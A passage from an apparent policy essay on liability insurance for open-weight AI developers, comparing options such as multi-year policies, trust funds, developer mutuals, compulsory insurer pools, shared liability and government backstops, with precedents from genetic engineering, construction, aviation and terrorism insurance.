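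In 2025 the justice ministry again considered whether to make cover compulsory, this time for laboratories and factories that work with modified organisms. The German insurers' association replied in a letter, GDV's *Gentechnikgesetz (GenTG)* (2025). It said that such facilities could get cover and that it knew of no claims that would justify making it compulsory. But it added that few insurers offered this cover, that they assessed each case individually, and that many ordinary business policies now excluded genetic engineering. The association warned that an ordinance would make cover more expensive and perhaps scarcer, and that some facilities might have to stop operating because they could not get insurance. The ministry was still examining the idea in June 2026, according to Lobbyregister's *Deckungsvorsorgepflicht für gentechnische Anlagen* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's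 register of lobbying.

Insurers would gain customers from a compulsory rule, so their opposition to this one is a serious warning, though they may have wanted to keep control of their terms. They were still friendlier towards laboratories than Gen Re was towards crops. This fits the idea that insurers prefer an organism, or a model, that stays where its owner can control it, but German hostility to modified crops could also explain the difference.

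Austria's genetic engineering law, reproduced in JUSLINE's *§ 79j GTG Deckungsvorsorge*, does require liability insurance, with a minimum of €712,200 for small-scale releases and €4,069,700 per claim in other cases. It exempts the federal and state governments. These sums are far smaller than the billions in the AI proposals, and Austria appears to have had few field trials, if any, to test them.

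The Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol, in force since 2018, requires its members to make operators respond when living modified organisms damage biodiversity, but lets each country decide whether to require financial security. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Nagoya – Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol on Liability and Redress* (2022), 13 of the 44 reporting members required some form of financial security, and only six of those required insurance. Ten accepted evidence of a secure source of money. A study for the treaty's members found "high reluctance among insurers" and concluded that they were unlikely to be able to cover this kind of damage at all.

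*Financial Security Mechanisms to Cover Biodiversity Damage* (Faure and Jiang, 2023), which grew out of the same study, explains why insurers were reluctant to cover genetically modified crops. Swiss Re had considered the risk very low, but insurers couldn't tell how large a loss might be or what each country's courts would make operators pay. Many excluded everything connected with modified organisms, even the accidental mixing of crops, which is fairly predictable. Insurers could do the same with AI, and a developer's ordinary policy might then no longer cover even routine claims.

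Some of the largest seed companies, including BASF, Bayer, Corteva and Syngenta, responded with a contract called the Compact. Each company promises to pay for damage its own organisms do to biodiversity, up to set limits, and to accept binding arbitration. Only governments can claim, and they must show that the organism caused a measurable, significant change to a species or an ecosystem. A company doesn't have to prove that it has the money until the arbitrators have decided what it owes. That may be good enough for Bayer, but the same promise from an AI start-up would be no more secure than a coal company's self-bond.

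### Who bears what remains

Lawmakers could require the developer to pay for several years of insurance at release or to put money in a trust fund, or they could limit how long it stays liable. The table applies these options to the model with a 0.2% yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster, assuming fair prices and the same start-up and precaution. For the option that limits liability, it assumes the developer pays at release for a policy that lasts as long as the liability does.

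| What the law requires at release | Cost without the precaution | What the precaution saves | Who bears a disaster in year 3? | Who bears one in year 12? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year policy | $2 million | $2.8 million | The start-up up to its assets, then victims | The same |
| Ten-year policy, one payment | $19.8 million | $14.8 million | The insurer | The start-up up to its assets, then victims |
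| $20 million in trust | $20 million | $1.5 million | The trust and the start-up, up to $100 million, then victims | The same, if the money is still there |
| Five-year liability period | $10 million | $7.5 million | The insurer | Victims |

The ten-year policy works best in this example. French builders already buy something like it. Since 1978, French law has made them liable for serious defects for ten years and required them to insure that liability before work begins. The cover lasts for the whole period even if the builder goes out of business, but it depends on the insurer staying solvent. CBL, a New Zealand insurer with a large business in French building cover, collapsed in 2018 after setting aside too little for future claims.

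Price is the greater obstacle for AI. Trout reported yearly prices of 6% to 10% of the coverage limit. At those prices, ten years of cover with a $1 billion limit would cost $600 million to $1 billion, without a discount for a long policy. A developer with $1 billion would do better to deposit it in a trust and get it back if nothing went wrong.

A trust holding only the expected loss of $20 million would pay for 2% of the disaster. It would also give the start-up no extra reason to take care, because the start-up could never lose more than the $100 million it started with. A shared fund does better. If the developers of 50 such models each paid in $20 million, the fund would hold $1 billion, enough for one disaster. But the chance of two or more disasters in ten years would be about 26%, and taxpayers or victims would have to cover the shortfall. As with any levy, the payments would also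 have to be lower for safer models.

A fixed liability period reduces the premium by leaving victims to bear later losses. It also gives rich developers less reason to take precautions, because they would otherwise stay liable for as long as the model was in use. For Meta, which could pay the whole $1 billion, the precaution is worth its $5 million cost only if liability lasts at least four years. With a three-year limit, the precaution would save Meta about $4.5 million, less than it costs.

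The duty to insure can end before the liability does. Faure and Jiang point out that many countries require drivers to insure up to a set amount while leaving their liability unlimited, and lawmakers could limit the duration of compulsory cover in the same way. The developer would buy ten years of cover at release and remain liable afterwards. A developer like Meta would then still have to pay for a disaster in year 12. If the developer was a start-up that had closed by then, its victims would get nothing unless the state paid them. It would be more honest to settle in the statute whether the state would pay than to leave that to a parliament in the middle of a disaster.

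## Finding insurers to supply the cover

A law can require a developer to buy ten years of cover at release only if some insurer will sell it. At the end of 2026, no insurer appears to offer such a policy. The AI policies on sale are small and mostly cover a different risk. Many insurers are also preparing to exclude AI from the policies businesses already hold.

### What insurers sell

The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Among the specialist insurers Allen lists, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Trout's employer, offers up to $50 million per customer, Armilla offers up to $25 million, and Testudo began selling policies in January 2026. Munich Re's policy pays when a model performs worse than an agreed target, Armilla's covers problems such as false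 answers, and Testudo's covers businesses sued over their use of generative AI. These policies mainly protect companies that use AI, whereas open-weight developers also face the risk that strangers will misuse their published models.

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. The terms do not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether the policy covers catastrophes.

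George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, said the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Testudo sells AI insurance and may benefit if customers think cover is scarce, but he was also admitting that his own company could not meet the demand. Aon, which earns money by arranging cover, has said much the same about developers of the most advanced models.

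A developer can combine policies from several insurers, so six policies with $50 million limits could in principle provide $300 million of cover. However, AIUC, Testudo and Armilla all have ties to Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where groups of investors back insurance policies, so some of their limits may depend on the same investors or reinsurers.

Some experts expect supply to grow. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, think businesses could buy billions of dollars of cover for AI agents by 2030 if insurers share data on incidents and agree on standards. The lead writer and two others work for AIUC, and the contributors include staff of insurers, brokers, Anthropic and OpenAI. Even Trout and colleagues do not expect ordinary insurers to supply most of the money for catastrophes. Law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026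 that worries about insuring AI would prove exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some claims. Those payments are encouraging for everyday losses, but they are little evidence that insurers would cover a $2 billion cyberattack.

No insurer appears to have published a position on open-weight models, though some may have one that they share only with customers. The closest evidence is an AI extension to cyber policies that the insurer AXA XL launched in 2024. It covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that use someone else's service. Allen explains that insurers find it easier to assess a customer that controls both the model and its use. An open-weight developer loses control of both after release.

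### What insurers are excluding

Most cover for AI is accidental, because ordinary business policies neither mention AI nor exclude it. Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk insurers carry is "silent" in this way. Insurers are now trying to remove this cover. The Insurance Services Office, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, writes standard wording that many American insurers use. Since January 2026 it has offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, and it is considering others for AI agents.

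The standard definition, which Trout and colleagues quote, covers any machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create text, images, code or other content. A published language model fits this definition. A developer whose insurer uses the exclusion could therefore be insured for a visitor's fall on the office stairs but not for harm caused by its model.

More than 60 insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions, and by April 2026 state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests, according to press reports that Allen cites. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed wording that bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose its cover if a plaintiff merely alleged that AI was involved. Some insurers that file may never use the exclusions, and AIG said it had no current plans to do so. Allen's paper recommends licensing private auditors,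 and its sponsor, Fathom, is a non-profit that promotes such licensing.

Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers that AI exclusions would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed them. Marsh has a commercial reason to object because it is paid to find cover for its clients, but its size may still make insurers hesitate to impose them.

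### Why capacity runs out

Capacity is the amount of money insurers are willing to put at risk. To set it, an insurer has to add up every policy that might pay out because of the same event. Suppose an insurer can afford to lose $500 million if one model fails, and has sold $1 million policies to 5,000 businesses that might be running that model. If one in ten made a full claim, the insurer would owe $500 million, leaving no capacity to cover the developer.

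If those business policies excluded AI, the insurer could offer the whole $500 million to the developer. Nuclear insurers freed capacity for reactors in the same way. Exclusions could make compulsory cover easier to supply, but businesses harmed by the model could then recover their losses only if the developer were liable.

Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses caused by a failure of the underlying model, since three companies supply more than 80% of the models that businesses buy access to. They accept that without detailed records, insurers often can't tell whether the model or the customer's own set-up caused a loss. Leung and colleagues say reinsurers could treat the failure of a widely used model like a named hurricane, with a cap on the total payout, or exclude it and make insurers buy separate cover.

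Insurers need to know which customers use which model. The company behind a closed model has that information and could share it. For an open-weight model, an insurer would have to ask each customer, and some may not know which model is inside the software they bought. An insurer that assumes the worst will set aside more of its capacity for a model than it would if it knew who used it.

OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover is consistent with Trout's view that insurers would probably not supply much more than $500 million per developer, but OpenAI is a wealthy customer that keeps its strongest models closed. A start-up that publishes weights would probably get less. Insurers would also have to supply $5 billion in total if ten developers each needed $500 million.

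### When cover disappeared in 2001

Airlines lost required cover after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Their policies let insurers cancel war and terrorism cover at seven days' notice, and insurers did so within days. Insurers soon offered cover again for harm to people and property on the ground, but only up to $50 million, while aircraft owners and lenders often required many times that amount.

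The US and European governments stepped in as insurers or guarantors as the cancellations took effect, and planes kept flying. The US government insured airlines against war risks until 2014. Trout therefore overstates the effect on airlines in saying that commercial aviation and large construction projects stopped because bank loans often required insurance that nobody would sell.

Insurers might withdraw in the same way after the first disaster involving a published model. Governments rescued the airlines because their economies needed flights immediately. They would be under much less pressure to rescue open-weight releases, since people could keep using the models already published or pay for closed ones. New releases above the capability threshold would probably stop until insurers returned. Victims of earlier models would still have cover if the law had required developers to buy multi-year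 policies that insurers could not cancel.

In the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, Congress required insurers to offer terrorism cover to other businesses, which can decline it. If the Treasury certifies an attack and the industry's losses exceed $200 million, each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant types of insurance. The government then pays 80% of the rest, until total losses reach $100 billion. An insurer with $1 billion in those premiums and $700 million in claims would pay $300 million, and the government would pay $400 million.

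Insurers returned to the market. They pay nothing in advance for this protection, but the Treasury can recover some of its costs through later surcharges on policies. Trout and colleagues call the scheme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. Congress intended it to be temporary but has renewed it repeatedly.

### A mutual owned by developers

Trout's first choice is for AI developers to form a mutual. They would supply its capital, elect its board and pay premiums that reflect their risk, and the mutual would return any surplus. He expects it to charge less than other insurers and to spend more on safety research, because all its members would benefit. Developers could also lend it engineers who understand the models. Friedman notes that many of the largest American law firms insure one another through mutuals, though they compete.

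According to Trout, the McCarran-Ferguson Act exempts insurers from much of American antitrust law but not from its ban on boycotts, so the mutual could not arbitrarily refuse to cover a developer. It could still quote a very high premium, and a court would struggle to tell whether the premium reflected the risk or was meant to keep a rival out.

A mutual has only the money its members put in, plus whatever reinsurance it can buy. If eight developers wanted it to hold $2 billion from the start, each would have to contribute $250 million, which is more than the start-up in the worked example owns. If each instead paid $20 million a year, the mutual would need twelve and a half years without a claim to collect $2 billion. A mutual might therefore suit OpenAI or Google, but it would not help the developers least able to pay claims themselves.

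### A compulsory pool of insurers

Trout proposes that if developers do not form a mutual, the government should require insurers to offer cover through a joint underwriting association. American states have used these to supply medical malpractice insurance when ordinary insurers withdrew. A state typically makes membership a condition of selling other kinds of insurance, and members share the association's premiums and losses in proportion to their business.

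Such a pool would have enough money for the $2 billion disaster. American property and casualty insurers, which cover homes, cars, business liability and the like, collect roughly $1 trillion a year in premiums, so the loss would be about 0.2% of that. At this scale, insurers reluctant to cover AI are mostly unwilling rather than unable. Ability to pay would be a problem in a catastrophe the size of COVID-19, which would cost more than ten times the industry's annual premiums.

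If a pool charged AI developers too little, its members would recover the losses from their other customers, so people insuring homes and cars would subsidise risky releases in a way that is easy to overlook. The power to refuse cover seems to have mattered a great deal with Texas oil wells, but a pool of this kind often has to accept customers that nobody else wants. The law should therefore let the pool reject a model that fails inspection.

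The pool would probably have no competitors. Trout suggests that the government could regulate its premiums or let developers insure themselves through a mutual if the pool charged too much. He expects a pool to cost more than a mutual and to do less to prevent losses.

### Liability shared among developers

Under Friedman's proposal, if a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other developers would have to cover the rest. He took the idea from the state funds that pay policyholders when an insurer fails. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, estimated from factors such as the computing power it used, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, uses a similar formula to charge banks.

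Other developers would normally pay only after the company responsible had run out of money, which limits moral hazard. Friedman would allow exceptions, for example to keep a company with valuable safety research in business, and in those cases the payment could be a loan. Commercial insurance could pay first, and the other developers would then cover only the rest.

Shared liability would give developers a reason to help their competitors. The $5 million precaution that the start-up skips in the worked example would cut the other developers' expected bill by $14.25 million, so they would gain by paying for it themselves. But they would have to learn about the model before release and agree how to split the cost, and each would prefer the others to pay. Friedman proposes an antitrust exemption for such safety agreements. The start-up might also exaggerate its plans to release an unsafe model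 to get more money.

His suggested formula does not fit open weights well because it relies on computing power and revenue. Under it, a developer that distilled a dangerous model and gave it away would rank among the safest.

### Government money behind private insurers

Allen recommends preparing a three-layer scheme like the one for nuclear power. Private insurers would pay first, then the AI industry, and the federal government would cover losses above that. He wants Congress to wait for better loss data before setting the amounts. Some industry officials are already asking for a government backstop, which would move part of their companies' costs to taxpayers.

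The law would have to define the event that releases federal money. Allen cites the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack as a warning, because the drug company Merck fought its insurers until 2024 over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses. He suggests covering a defined category of "foundation model failure". That wording could leave out the main danger from open weights, because a model that helps a criminal plan an attack has not technically failed. Defining the event by the harm done would work better.

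Trout and colleagues say the government could attach conditions to its promise, such as safety requirements or premiums. It could also give insurers summary results from classified tests of what models can do. These would be especially useful for open-weight models, because the insurer has to judge the model before release.

### The government as insurer

The most ambitious remedy is a compulsory government insurance scheme that charges a fee for each training run. To set the fee, Trout (2024) proposed in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that a government agency would estimate how much damage various disasters could do, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely they were.

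To encourage honest answers, Trout would pay experts by a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say. Experts earn more if their answer is more common than the group predicted. If the group expected 10% of its members to put the risk above 1% and 25% did, those who gave that answer would earn more. In theory, honesty is the best strategy for anyone who expects most of the others to be honest. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

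He would spend the fees on safety research that developers choose to support, with extra public money for projects that have many backers. Under the formula he borrows, a project that received $1 million from each of five developers would end up with $25 million, while one that received $5 million from a single developer would get nothing extra. The research could be useful, but money spent on it would not be available to victims, so taxpayers would still have to compensate them. The programme's main purpose is to make developers pay for risks in advance. For the worst disasters that may be all it can do, because a government might be unable to pay either.

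### How each remedy affects the start-up

The table applies these remedies to the start-up and the $2 billion disaster in the worked example. It assumes that the law makes developers liable for misuse, that premiums are fair and that the market has eight developers.

| Remedy | What the precaution saves the start-up | Worth $5 million? | Who pays for the disaster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual that charges every member the same | $1.9 million | No | The eight members |
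| Mutual or compulsory pool that can verify the precaution | $15 million | Yes | The members, or the insurers in the pool |
| Shared liability without insurance | $0.75 million | No | The start-up pays $100 million and the other developers $1.9 billion |
| $300 million private policy with free government cover above it | $2.25 million | No | The insurer pays $300 million and taxpayers $1.7 billion |
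| The same, if the government charges by risk | $15 million | Yes | The insurer pays $300 million and the government $1.7 billion |
| Government insurer with a fee based only on computing power | Nothing | No | The government |

Free government cover would most weaken rich developers' incentive to take precautions, much as a low limit on liability would. Meta would save only $2.25 million by taking a precaution that would otherwise save it $15 million. Lawmakers could avoid this by having the government pay victims quickly and then reclaim the money from any developer that could afford it.

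### Would closed developers share the risk?

Shared liability, a mutual, and the middle layer of Allen's scheme would all make some developers pay for disasters that others caused. Suppose four of the eight developers keep their models closed and each have a 0.25% yearly chance of a $2 billion disaster, while the other four publish their weights and each have a 1% chance. These figures are invented, and supporters of open weights would dispute them. Fair premiums would be $5 million for each closed developer and $20 million for each open one. If all eight paid the same premium, each would pay $12.5 million, and the closed developers would want to leave and form their own mutual because they would be subsidizing the open ones by $30 million a year.

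If the mutual charged its members by risk, closed developers would not subsidize open ones. But one disaster involving an open model could still wipe out the mutual's reserves, and closed developers would have to help replace them. They would probably demand a say over their rivals' releases, as they would under a copy of the nuclear scheme.

Closed developers have reasons to share some of the cost. Trout and colleagues argue that an AI accident as notorious as Three Mile Island would damage every leading developer's reputation. When closed developers ban dangerous users, some of those users may switch to open-weight models. OpenAI releases both open-weight and closed models, so it might accept a rule that a company with only closed models would oppose. These reasons are probably not enough to make closed developers volunteer to guarantee a start-up's release for billions of dollars.

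Trout's government programme has a similar problem. He would set a developer's fee using its competitors' survey answers but not its own, so closed developers could raise the fees of open ones by exaggerating the danger. He wants most respondents to be independent experts, which would reduce this bias. A fee based only on computing power would instead favour open developers, because they tend to train smaller models.

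Insurers would carry the risk in a compulsory pool, so closed developers would not have to agree to it. The pool could supply the first few hundred million dollars of cover, and the government could sell cover above that at a price that reflects each model's risk. Insurers would object to joining, and taxpayers would still be exposed to the largest losses, but an open-weight start-up could buy cover without needing its competitors' permission to publish.
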